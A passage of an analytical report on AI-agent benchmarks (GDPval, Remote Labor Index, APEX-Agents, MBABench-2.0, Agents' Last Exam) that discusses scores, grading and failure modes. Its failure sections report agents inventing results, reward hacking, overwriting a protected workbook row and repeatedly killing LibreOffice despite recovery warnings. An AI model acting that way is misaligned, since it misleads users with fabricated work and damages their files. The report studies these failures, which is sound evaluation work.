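Patwardhan and colleagues accept this criticism and have tested part of it. They cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had difficulty working out the missing context. This supports the criticism, although newer models may do better. OpenAI says it plans more interactive tests.

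Brand and Burnham also question what the graders reward. OpenAI has published little about how it gets experts to think like a paying customer instead of reacting to how polished the work looks. The graders had to justify their choices in writing, and they had the files needed to check the work. But Opus 4.1's strong formatting helped it rank first, and a client might care less about formatting than about a mistake that takes longer than two hours to find.

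Some tasks are also becoming outdated. More than half depend on web research, and Brand and Burnham found dead links in two of the 220 tasks. About 5% assume a date that has passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if it were in the future. A newer agent can look up what happened, which gives it an unfair advantage over the professional, who had to predict it.

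Five public tasks per occupation are too few to support claims about a particular job. The smallest fields in Agents' Last Exam have the same limitation.

### GDPval-AA and its ratings

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so the testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, with AI judges. According to its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, every model attempts the 220 public tasks in the same harness, Stirrup, with a shell and web access. This makes the comparison between models fairer than in OpenAI's first test, where Claude, Gemini and Grok ran in their companies' own apps.

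The judges compare two models' deliverables without being told which model made which. The first version used one judge, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Version 2.1 uses a panel, which should reduce the effect of any one judge's bias.

The results are Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. On the usual scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win this share of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win:

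1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In the first version, GPT-5.2 had a rating of 1428 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 1399. This 29-point lead is very small, since it means GPT-5.2 should win only about 54% of the time.

A late 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with a score of 1866. Scores in this version are relative to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes at 1600. If version 2.1 uses the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of its comparisons with that model.

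But this 82% isn't a win rate against professionals. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a rating of 1866 has no meaning on its own. Ratings from different versions aren't comparable, so the rise from 1428 to 1866 doesn't measure progress. Comparing models with people requires judges to rate human work too. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, version 2 did use professionals' work to anchor its scale. Even then, the result would depend on AI judges' opinions of human work, which may differ from experts' opinions.

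### Buying finished freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses work that people have already completed, usually for a client. Scale AI says freelance work suits such a test because each project is self-contained and has a brief, a price and a deliverable.

Mazeika and colleagues posted a job on Upwork for each kind of work they wanted and bought past projects from the freelancers who applied. The 358 freelancers they recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform and earned about $23,000 there. They supplied 550 projects at an average price of $41. After removing unsuitable projects and adding some digital work from elsewhere, the researchers had 240 projects.

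Each project consists of the brief, the client's files and the freelancer's deliverable. In one, the client supplies five pictures of new earbuds and wants a 3D model and five short animations that show off the earbuds' features. In another, the client has a floor plan, photos and measurements of an apartment and wants three bathroom designs, six furniture layouts and a set of technical drawings.

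The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took hundreds of hours. The freelancers reported these figures themselves, but the longer projects tended to cost more, which suggests the times are roughly right.

### Would a client accept the work?

Evaluators see the brief, the freelancer's deliverable and the agent's, then give the agent's work one of three ratings. The lowest means the agent's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's does, or is so much worse that a reasonable client wouldn't accept it. The middle rating means it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work and the client would accept it. The highest means it is also better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive a middle or high rating by majority vote of three evaluators.

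Evaluators accept a small flaw in an agent's deliverable if the client accepted a similar flaw in the freelancer's. But they know which deliverable came from an agent and have been trained on mistakes typical of AI, which could make them stricter with agents than GDPval's graders are.

Mazeika and colleagues checked for both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. They reviewed every acceptance, since there were so few, and two of them re-evaluated a random sample of 50 projects. The two found no wrongly rejected work, but with a sample that small, the true rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as 5.8%. That would put the best agent's automation rate at about 8% instead of 2.5%. The two also knew which work was the agent's, so they might have shared any bias the original evaluators had.

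Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every deliverable fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree about 94% of the time. The figure is good evidence that evaluators agreed that most of the work was bad, but little evidence that they would agree on which work was good. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents improve. An evaluation took only 11.4 minutes on average in 2025 because most deliverables had obvious faults, and closer cases will need more time.

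### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Manus, a commercial agent, led at first with 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had 2.1%, GPT-5 had 1.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was last with 0.8%. Manus completed six projects, for which the freelancers had charged a total of $1,720, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set, so Manus succeeded mostly on cheaper projects.

The table gives the main steps since then, from the July 2026 standings in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Each number of projects is calculated from the corresponding rate.

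| Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Early reports, including Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. The difference is less than one project, which is much smaller than the uncertainty due to chance. With 240 projects, a 95% range for Fable 5 runs from about 11% to 20%. The July standings don't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which would probably score higher.

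Some of the increase comes from giving agents more time and better tools. In 2025, agents in the researchers' own desktop setup had one hour per project by default, and no agent could spend more than $30 on model fees. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that each of the three newest models could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and with a powerful graphics processor if the project needed one. A second agent acted as a demanding client and criticized the work until it was satisfied or the money ran out.

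The results for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are easier to compare because both used this arrangement in the Claude Code harness. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects. Its budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, but it also cost more per word of output, so the larger budget probably didn't buy three times as much work. Most of the difference in completed projects probably comes from the model.

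Fable 5's failures were also less obvious than those of earlier agents. One project asks for a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's picture of the ring looked far better than earlier agents' did, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety judged that a client wouldn't have accepted any of the three Fable 5 deliverables it chose as illustrations.

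Failed work is harder to grade automatically when it looks more polished. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it to match the human verdicts on four earlier agents. The judge then estimated a rate of 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, nearly three times and more than twice the rates based on human grading. It still ranked the agents in almost the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no textures. A judge would have missed this if it never opened the 3D file.

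This result suggests that high ratings from GDPval-AA's AI judges could also overstate how good the work is, even if the judges rank models correctly. The risk should be lower than on the Remote Labor Index because a model can read a report or spreadsheet more easily than it can inspect a 3D scene.

### Criticisms of the Remote Labor Index

Brand and Burnham object that the index covers much less remote work than its name implies. Evaluators must be able to view or hear each deliverable in a web browser, which favors design, video, audio and 3D models over work such as back-end programming. Mazeika and colleagues also left out most legal work, for privacy reasons.

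They also left out writing, because AI could already do many of the writing projects and including them "would not provide much information". This makes sense for tracking progress on the remaining work, but it lowers the automation rate, so the rate doesn't measure the share of freelance work that AI can do.

Mazeika and colleagues accept that an agent could score 100% and still do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded. But they argue that their mix of work is closer to real freelancing than that of earlier benchmarks, which concentrate on software, research and writing. They have good evidence on length, since the average time matches that of 275 completed Upwork jobs. Their evidence on the type of work is weaker because they estimated Upwork's mix from its list of categories, counting a category with a thousand jobs the same as one with ten. They note in an appendix that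 the actual jobs lean more toward software, which agents do relatively well.

Another complaint is that the first tests held the agents back. Brand and Burnham point out that the agents had little time and few suitable programs. Popular tools such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux computers they used, and some agents had to make videos with a generator that garbled text. The benchmark's team replied that it had since extended the time limit and installed more software, and that Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% with these changes. That is a good answer for the models of early 2026, but the tests still don't show what an agent could do with the software most designers use.

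The published rates also seem to include the ten projects that anyone can download. Mazeika and colleagues say they score agents only on the 230 private projects, but rates such as 6.25% and 8.33% correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, not 230. Training on all ten public projects would raise a model's rate by at most about four percentage points.

### Why were the 2025 results so different?

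Part of the contrast comes from comparing different systems, since Opus 4.1 led on GDPval and Manus on the Remote Labor Index. But GPT-5 was tested on both. Patwardhan and colleagues put its win rate on GDPval at 39.0% in their cost analysis, and its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 1.7%. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences between the tests.

Data from GDPval suggest that satisfying a client is easier than winning a comparison with a professional. Patwardhan and colleagues gave other experts the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. These experts rated about 29% of them as bad or worse and roughly half as acceptable but weaker than the professional's work. In 23% of cases, they preferred GPT-5's version. If about 70% of the losing deliverables were usable, experts would have accepted roughly 80% of GPT-5's work overall. Grading GDPval by acceptance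 instead of preference would therefore have raised GPT-5's score.

The Remote Labor Index's standard is also closer to GDPval's than it sounds, because its evaluators too compare the agent's work with a professional's, in this case the freelancer's. More than a third of the agents' deliverables in 2025 were incomplete, and a GDPval grader would probably not have preferred a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

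Task length may not explain why agents did worse on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval. The median project in the Remote Labor Index takes more than twice as long as the median public task in GDPval, and within GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, the newer agents did as well on long projects as on short ones, or slightly better. The agents couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which may be quick for a musician, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

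APEX-Agents is further evidence against task length as the main cause. Its tasks take professionals about two hours on average, but the best score in February 2026 was 30%, far below the best on GDPval. The two benchmarks are graded differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but short tasks can clearly be hard. Length probably matters much less across different kinds of work than among similar office tasks.

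**Clear or vague instructions.** Differences in how clear the instructions are can explain only a small part of the gap. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests that models benefited from GDPval's detailed instructions, while freelancers' briefs leave more unsaid. Models do worse when requests are vague, as the shortened GDPval tasks showed. But Mazeika and colleagues removed or repaired briefs that lacked necessary information, and Brand and Burnham found that both benchmarks supply everything the agent needs. The apartment brief even specifies the minimum width of the pictures in pixels.

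The kind of work is the explanation that fits best. The agents' few successes on the Remote Labor Index in 2025 were in report writing, simple sound editing, image generation, and code for interactive charts. A model can do these jobs mostly with text or with one call to an image or audio generator. The failures were concentrated in projects such as architecture and games, where the agent had to look at its own work and correct it, often across several files that had to match.

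GDPval shows some of the same weakness in visual checking. Before Patwardhan and colleagues adjusted GPT-5's instructions, 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. Telling it to turn its files into images and inspect them helped reduce this to 64%, and the new instructions raised its win rate by five points. However, most GDPval deliverables depend less on visual checking than an animation does.

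Leaving out writing also contributed, but not much. If the Remote Labor Index had included the three excluded writing categories, each of average size, and the best agent had completed half of those projects, its automation rate would have been about 8%, still far below 47.6%.

Nobody has separated these causes in a controlled experiment. In a useful one, the same evaluators would grade both sets of deliverables with the same three ratings. If agents still did far better on GDPval's tasks, the difference would have to come from the work or the conditions in which the agents did it.

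### Has the gap narrowed?

Agents score much higher on office documents than on freelance projects, and whether that gap has grown depends on how one measures it. In the first results, the best GDPval score, for office documents, was 45 percentage points higher than the best automation rate, for freelance projects, and 19 times as high. By February 2026, the scores were 74% and about 4%, so the difference had grown to 70 points while the ratio had barely changed. In percentage points, agents had improved quickly at office documents and hardly at all at freelance projects.

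Fable 5's 15.8% on freelance projects changed that. Even if a model had won or tied every GDPval comparison by July 2026, the ratio between the two scores would have been only about six to one, so agents have clearly been catching up on freelance projects in relative terms. But the gap in percentage points was wider than in 2025. It was at least 58 points, because the best GDPval score was already 74% in February.

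The two measures may soon converge. GDPval scores can rise by at most another 26 points from the February figure, whereas the automation rate can rise by more than 80. If agents keep improving at design, video and 3D work, the gap in points will shrink, but partly because of the ceiling on GDPval. OpenAI would need a stronger comparison than a single expert's deliverable to measure how much better than professionals agents have become at office work. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this and suggest replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models. The test would remain useful for ranking models, but it would no longer compare them with paid professionals.

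## How do agents do in finance, consulting and law?

Bennett and colleagues reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 68.6% of the tasks in the revised APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. A month later, the same model in Claude Code had passed only 7.9% of the financial modeling tasks in MBABench-2.0, and the best agent had passed 15.8%, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*. Experts wrote the tasks in both benchmarks, and the scores seem to differ mainly because the criteria for a pass differ.

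### Work inside a simulated project

Before writing any tasks for APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers how they spend their time. Core work such as modeling, research and drafting took up 47% of it, and messages and meetings took up another 28%. APEX-Agents tests only the core work, so even a very high score would be weak evidence of how well an agent would do the rest of these jobs.

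The first version had 33 simulated projects, which the team calls worlds. In one, a consulting firm plans the international expansion of a wellness company. An agent can search the files left by the experts who acted out the project, and it can use nine applications, including mail, chat and a spreadsheet program. It can't search the web or ask anyone for clarification.

The tasks lean toward calculation and research. Of the 160 banking tasks, 88 are discounted cash flow valuations or sensitivity analyses. The valuations convert a company's expected future cash into today's money, and the sensitivity analyses show how a result changes when an assumption does. The 160 law tasks include 47 on legal research and 30 on contract review, but only six on drafting motions.

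### A task with one number as its answer

In the task about the price-to-earnings ratio of the company with the stock ticker KVUE, an agent can easily pick the wrong input. It must use the share price implied by the valuation model, which may differ from the market price. It must also use diluted earnings per share, which account for shares the company may still have to issue. Using the market price or undiluted earnings would still produce a plausible ratio.

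A task that asks for one number, such as a ratio, needs little more than a single true-or-false criterion, that the reply gives the correct number. Of the 480 tasks, 92 have only one criterion. The LLM judge receives the reply and any changes to the files, but not the steps the agent took. An agent that gives the right number therefore passes such a task even if nobody could retrace its calculation.

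The main score, Pass@1, is the percentage of tasks an agent fully passes on a single attempt. Vidgen and colleagues estimated it by running each agent eight times on each task. Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall score, 24.0%, and the best scores by profession were 27.3% in banking, 25.9% in law and 22.7% in consulting. Results varied a lot from run to run. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no agent passed more than 13.4% of the tasks all eight times.

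### From 24.0% to 68.6%

Agents have almost certainly improved since January, but these two scores don't show by how much, because the test also changed. Version 1.1 has clearer tasks, which raised scores, and it uses a new judge and new instructions. The new tasks otherwise look similar to the old ones. They average 3.98 criteria each, down from 4.06, and Mercor lists 14% of them as requiring a file, up from 12%.

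The way experts wrote the original tasks may also have lowered the January scores. They could test drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and keep making a task harder until those models failed. These three models all scored between 18.3% and 18.4%, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which weren't used to test drafts, scored 24.0% and 23.0%. This could explain why Flash beat the larger Pro model, which is otherwise odd. It is only a guess, since Grok 4 wasn't used either and scored 15.2%. If it is right, some of the later rise came from evaluating models that experts hadn't used to test drafts.

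Other changes could have lowered the new scores. According to Mercor, agents had at most 100 steps per task in the leaderboard runs, down from 250 in January. The new judge's wrongful rejections also turned some passes into failures. If those errors were independent, even a perfect agent would pass a four-item task four times in a row only about a quarter of the time. GPT-6 Astra passed 56.3% of all tasks four times out of four, so the errors probably cluster, and a score well above 68.6% should be possible.

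Running Gemini 3 Flash on version 1.1 would give a much better estimate of the improvement, because any change in its score would come from the benchmark, not the model. Since September, Mercor has tested Claude Opus 5.5 for the leaderboard, so 68.6% may no longer be the highest score.

### Building a financial model from scratch

*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) has 101 tasks that each require an agent to build a whole financial model. The agent starts with a workbook containing instructions, assumptions and a list of questions, along with a style guide like those firms give their staff. Finance experts wrote all the tasks, and they estimate that the longest would take 33 hours for a modeler with at least three years' experience.

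One of the harder tasks, DayMonthYear, would take about nine hours. The agent has to forecast a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement for every day of a ten-year period, then value the company and answer 130 questions. If a cost averages $100 a day but the company incurs it only on weekdays, the forecast has to charge $140 each weekday, or 7/5 of the average, to reach the correct weekly total of $700. The valuation is also circular because it depends on the company's cost of capital, which in turn depends on the value of its shares. The agent has to start from a guess and recalculate until the two are consistent. Each step is fairly simple, but a mistake on the first day carries through to the other 3,652 days.

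Code then compares the 130 answers with the expert's, and the agent fails the task if any answer is wrong. A correct number also fails if the agent typed it in without a formula, because a reviewer can't tell where it came from. A reply that gave only the correct price-to-earnings ratio would therefore fail.

Correct answers are one of 129 grading criteria, of which 105 to 126 apply to each task. The other 128 cover matters such as clear labels, built-in error checks and right-aligned numbers. Code checks 19 of those 128, and an LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks the remaining 109. The criteria have four levels of importance, and a passing workbook may violate at most one at the top level, two at the second, three at the third and two at the lowest.

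Only Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic app, answered all 130 questions correctly, but it still failed because it had two top-level violations, one more than allowed. It hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and its valuation model broke when key inputs changed substantially. The workbook might still have satisfied a manager who needed the valuation that afternoon, but not one who expected to move the start date next quarter.

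### How much depends on the pass mark

| | APEX-Agents 1.1 | MBABench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 in banking, consulting and law | 101 in finance |
| Expert time per task | About 1.8 hours on average (estimate for the first version) | Up to 33 hours |
| Source of information | About 167 files per world, plus messages | One workbook and a style guide |
| Usual deliverable | A written reply (206 of 240 tasks) | A complete workbook |
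| Criteria per task | About 4 on average | 105 to 126 |
| Requirement for a pass | Meet every criterion | Get every answer right and violate at most eight other criteria |
| Best score | 68.6% | 15.8% |

Scores on MBABench-2.0 depend heavily on the pass mark. On tasks rated Medium or harder, the best agent got every answer right 59% of the time, and the top agents solved most of the Easy tasks. If correct answers had been enough to pass, the best score on the full set would have been around 60% or higher, not far below the 68.6% on APEX-Agents. Most of the gap between that and the actual best score of 15.8% comes from how the agents built and presented their workbooks.

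A long list of criteria can greatly lower an agent's pass rate even if the agent is just as reliable on each criterion. Suppose an agent meets each criterion 90% of the time, and its failures are independent. It would meet all four criteria of a typical APEX-Agents task 66% of the time (0.9⁴). On MBABench-2.0, if all 128 criteria other than correct answers applied, it would stay within the permitted violations only about 2% of the time. At 95% per criterion, the figures would be 81% and 39%. These aren't predictions, because real failures aren't independent and some criteria are easier to meet than others. Aligning numbers, for example, is easier than finding the right valuation.

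The mean scores fit this explanation. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code averaged 90.1 out of 100 at its maximum effort setting, even though it passed few tasks. That average is less impressive than it looks, because returning the original workbook unchanged would score around 50.

Comparing harnesses suggests the same thing. GPT-6 Astra passed 16 tasks in Codex but only eight in ChatGPT, while the share of tasks with correct answers varied fairly little across commercial products. Poeltl and colleagues conclude that the harness strongly affects the workbook's quality. That is plausible, but each agent attempted each task only once, so some of the eight-task difference could be luck.

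### Is the MBABench-2.0 standard too strict?

Poeltl and colleagues describe their pass rate as an upper bound on the share of acceptable workbooks, because a workbook can pass with some violations and the judge misses others. In a comparison with human experts, the judge missed 11.1% of real violations and wrongly reported violations on 1.82% of the criteria that workbooks met.

The second error rate is much lower, but it applies to far more criteria. If a workbook has eight real violations, the most the rule could allow, all on criteria that the judge checks, the judge would on average miss about one and add about two false ones. Some workbooks that should pass under the rule will therefore fail. The pass rate is still lenient compared with a standard of no violations, but an employer wouldn't necessarily use that standard.

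The benchmark also has no human pass rate. Poeltl and colleagues argue that one would depend too much on the modelers' experience, their time limit and whether anyone reviewed their work first. They point out that experts' solutions, modified where necessary, satisfy each criterion the judge checks. Each criterion is therefore achievable, but an experienced modeler on a deadline might not meet enough of them at once to pass. Human experts fell well short of full marks on FinProBench, so professionals might fail many of these tasks too. A pass rate of 15.8% is good evidence that agents rarely meet this standard, but it doesn't show how far they are behind people.

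### Task length and missing information

Agents give more wrong answers on harder tasks. The best agent on the Hard tasks in MBABench-2.0 got every answer right only 45% of the time. In *MBABench*, the first version of the benchmark, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) found that the best average score fell from 92.4 out of 100 on easy tasks to 72.6 on medium-hard ones. Harder tasks usually take longer too, so these results can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

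In APEX-Agents, longer tasks weren't clearly harder. Experts estimated that the law tasks would take 2.4 hours on average and the banking tasks 1.4 hours, and the law tasks also had more criteria (4.6 versus 2.9). Yet in January the best scores in the two professions were less than two percentage points apart. But all of these tasks are fairly short. When other experts did 96 of the benchmark's tasks from scratch, they took 1.37 hours on average, less than the estimate of 1.70.

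Agents score lower on MBABench-2.0 than on APEX-Agents 1.1, even though they start MBABench-2.0 tasks with nearly all the information they need in one place. In APEX-Agents 1.1, they have to search for some of that information, and Bennett and colleagues found that searching the messages raised Fable 5.1's success on individual tasks by 24.3%. Missing or scattered information therefore can't explain the lower scores on MBABench-2.0.

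The pass mark is therefore the best explanation for the gap between the two benchmarks, though longer and harder tasks also contribute. MBABench-2.0 shows the pass mark's effect on its own tasks directly, since the same workbooks produce both rates. Its effect on the gap is an inference, because the benchmarks' tasks also differ. Someone could test this by using the MBABench-2.0 rubric to grade the 20 banking tasks in APEX-Agents 1.1 that require a file.

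### Other tests of the same professions

The same model can also score very differently on other finance tests. GPT-5 scored 81% on Snorkel AI's *SnorkelFinance*, an older set of 290 questions about company filings, but 27.3% on the banking tasks in the first version of APEX-Agents. SnorkelFinance gives the agent tools that list the company's tables and show what each contains, so it has much less searching to do. The arithmetic in a sample question, dividing one figure for intangible assets by another, is no easier than dividing a share price by earnings.

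Fable 5.1 also led Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* in October with an accuracy of 76.67%, almost ten times its pass rate on MBABench-2.0 in Claude Code, although both tests involve building financial models in Excel. The reason for the gap is hard to establish because the Vals AI benchmark is proprietary. If its accuracy figure includes partial credit, the better comparison is with Fable 5.1's average of 90.1.

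Scores on private tests of financial work also differ widely. Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.4% on Vals AI's Finance Agent, while the best model on SnorkelFinance 2.0, Grok 4.6, scored only 25.1%. Snorkel AI describes SnorkelFinance 2.0 as a mix of evidence gathering, analysis and compliance. A bank choosing an agent would learn more from grading agents on a few of its own past projects than from either score.

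Scores on MBABench-2.0 may soon rise. GPT-6 Astra in Codex still led Snorkel AI's list in late November, but the top three didn't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2, the leaders on Agents' Last Exam. Those two models may not have been tested on MBABench-2.0 yet.

*Evaluating Frontier Agents on End-to-End Investment Banking Workflows* describes a test built with 175 bankers. An agent receives a request from a senior banker and returns the several files a junior banker would hand over, such as a financial model, a slide deck and a summary email. Some of these tasks took bankers up to eight hours. Getting all the files right is harder than getting a single workbook right, because a late correction to the model also has to be made in the slides and the email.

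There is less evidence about law and consulting. Gemini 4 Argon had the best score on SnorkelLegal, 46.0%, but that test is also private. APEX-Agents 1.1 has 80 tasks in each field, but only ten of the law tasks and four of the consulting tasks require the agent to produce a file. Its scores therefore mostly measure whether an agent can find and state the right answer, and are weak evidence of whether it could draft a contract or prepare a client's slides.

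## What goes wrong when agents fail?

Sun and colleagues describe several failed runs by Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, three of which are covered below. In each one, the agent handed in work that was only partly finished.

### Three failed runs

In the mold simulation, the agent opened the project in Moldex3D and started entering the process settings. It should then have run the solver, which does the calculations, and copied the results into a file. Instead, it submitted a results file with some numbers it had estimated rather than read from a finished simulation. It scored 0.476, which probably means nearly half the numbers were within the 1% tolerance. An engineer who received the file couldn't have told the estimates from the calculated values, so even the correct numbers would have been of little use.

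The orchestral task starts with a recording of a piece for 27 instruments. The agent must produce a printable score, a music file in MIDI format (which stores notes as data) and a screenshot of the notation software. The agent found a matching project in Dorico and exported the MIDI file, but Sun and colleagues could not confirm that it had produced the other two files. The task gives no points unless all three are present, so the agent scored zero. The grader never compared the notes with the reference, so the run is no evidence of how well the agent can transcribe music.

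The third job was to settle disagreements about nine chest X-rays. Two readers had each drawn a box around a suspected area of collapsed lung, and the agent had to inspect every image and choose the better box. It looked closely at only a few images and relied on the boxes' coordinates and rules of thumb for the rest, then filled in all three required tables for all nine patients. It scored 0.333. Guessing between two boxes would be right about half the time, so correct choices in the cases it skimmed are weak evidence of skill.

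### How two language models sorted the failures

Sun and colleagues also classified the failed runs of this one system, leaving out those that ran out of time or computing resources.

| Category | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong strategy | 30% | Breaking a stated requirement or choosing an unsuitable method, for reasons other than missing expertise |
| Missing domain knowledge | 25% | Mistakes that an expert in the field would have avoided |
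| Early abandonment | 17% | Stopping too soon or leaving out deliverables |
| Output format | 10% | Files in the wrong format, place or structure |
| Programming errors | 8% | Faulty logic, calculations or data processing |
| Invention of data | 6% | Making up data or results instead of computing them |
| Interface trouble | 4% | Failed interactions with a graphical program or browser |

Two language models produced these labels. For each failed run, OpenAI's Codex read a log of the agent's actions and the grader's output, then wrote a summary of what the agent did right and wrong. It had to cite a record for every claim, but Sun and colleagues told it not to read the full transcript, to limit costs. GPT-4o then assigned a category to each summary.

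GPT-4o therefore couldn't correct anything that Codex had missed or misunderstood. The citations make invented events less likely, but they help less with causes, because a log can show that an agent never ran the solver without showing why. Sun and colleagues don't report comparing the labels with a human expert's. They also define interface trouble as an external problem but count it among the agent's own execution errors.

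Language models can also misread agents' behavior in a predictable way. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that LLM judges took a confident closing message as evidence that an agent had completed its task. Codex was less likely to make this mistake because it could see the grader's verdict, but a confident explanation in the log might still have influenced its account of what went wrong.

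The categories also overlap. The mold run could count as invention of data or early abandonment. It could also count as missing domain knowledge, since an expert wouldn't have guessed the results. The percentages depend on how GPT-4o labeled such cases. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) had GPT-5.5 label 526 failures on very long programming tasks, with a written rule that resolves some overlaps by having any sign of cheating override the other labels. Under that rule, 15.4% of the failures were labeled reward hacking, meaning the agent tried to get credit without doing the task properly.

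The order of the top two categories in the table also depends on only a few runs. Opus 4.7 failed about 132 public tasks in Claude Code, so the five-point gap between wrong strategy and missing knowledge is at most six or seven runs. Moving four runs from the larger category to the smaller would reverse the order.

### Is missing knowledge the main problem?

Sun and colleagues conclude that agents are held back mainly by a lack of domain knowledge, not by an inability to carry out the work. They base this on two groups of failures that together make up roughly three-quarters of the total: missing knowledge and invented data (31%), and wrong strategy and early abandonment (47%).

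But these are different faults. Sun and colleagues count a failure as wrong strategy only if missing expertise did not cause it. An agent that stops early may know what remains to be done. Only the 25% in the knowledge category directly supports their conclusion, and even that figure may be too high. They instructed GPT-4o to use this category if the answer to "Would a domain expert have avoided this mistake?" was yes. An expert would have avoided most of the mistakes in the table, including forgetting to export a PDF.

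The failures in the documented runs don't look much like gaps in knowledge either. In the mold run, the agent had the project open and a template listing the numbers it needed. In another run, it had to animate a singer to match a reference video of about 13.6 seconds. It submitted about four seconds with the movements toned down, and it takes no specialist training to see that this is too short.

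Some failures in the other categories may come from a lack of knowledge. An agent that doesn't know how engineers build a part may choose a bad method, and the log would show only the method. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab's benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, has a likely example. Agents read the dimensions of a support bracket from an engineering drawing and built a plausible 3D model, but its geometry was wrong because they hadn't kept track of which dimension belonged to which feature.

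Results from finance are some evidence against the idea that agents fail mainly because they lack expert knowledge. On the 20 tasks in *FinProBench*, the human experts' work was best on data accuracy, completeness of structure, compliance and presentation, but the agent Qoder led on depth of analysis. If agents mainly lacked expertise, analysis should have been one of their weakest points. This may not hold in fields such as mold design, which probably appear much less in models' training data.

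Giving the agent an expert's written procedure and rerunning the tasks it failed would directly test whether it lacked the knowledge to do them. If missing knowledge is the main cause, the pass rate should rise sharply. Developers could use the result to choose a fix, because a manual won't help an agent that ignores its instructions, and a checklist of required files won't teach an agent how to set up a simulation.

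### Scripts in place of professional software

About 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam list graphical software as the main tool, but most agents wrote scripts instead and used graphical interfaces for only a small share of their actions. Sun and colleagues think agents do this because they lack specialized knowledge of the intended software.

However, scripts are often the better choice, as the higher scores of agents with a shell suggest, and Agents' Last Exam generally allows them. Avoiding the software also doesn't explain the documented failures well, because the agent did use Moldex3D, Dorico and, for the animation, the 3D program Blender.

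Results from *OSWorld 2.0* help show when scripting is a fault. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs, while Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between these methods and the graphical interface. GPT-5.5 scored zero on fewer tasks (19% compared with 31%), but it also completed fewer. It completed 13.0%, while Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% or 18.2%, depending on whether it could take several actions at once. The models differ in too many other ways for these figures to show which approach is better.

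In one task, the agent had to add approved purchases to a workbook while new messages changed the rules. GPT-5.5 directly edited the code inside the workbook file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one approval. Another task called for Morph, an effect that makes objects on one slide change smoothly into those on the next. GPT-5.5 replaced it with a series of rendered frames. Opus 4.7 worked in the presentation program but also produced pictures instead of the effect.

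A script is fine if the finished file has everything the recipient needs, as a table of figures might. It is a fault if the recipient expects an editable slide or video timeline and gets a flat picture, or if the script replaces a calculation that only the professional program can do, such as the mold simulation.

An agent that bypasses the interface can also harm the user's other work. One agent, blocked by an unexpected message, repeatedly shut down the office program LibreOffice and ignored warnings about recovering documents.

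### What has changed in newer models

Studies of newer models use different tasks and categories, so their figures can't be compared directly with those for Opus 4.7. The most recent studies cover Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which are older than the current leaders on Agents' Last Exam.

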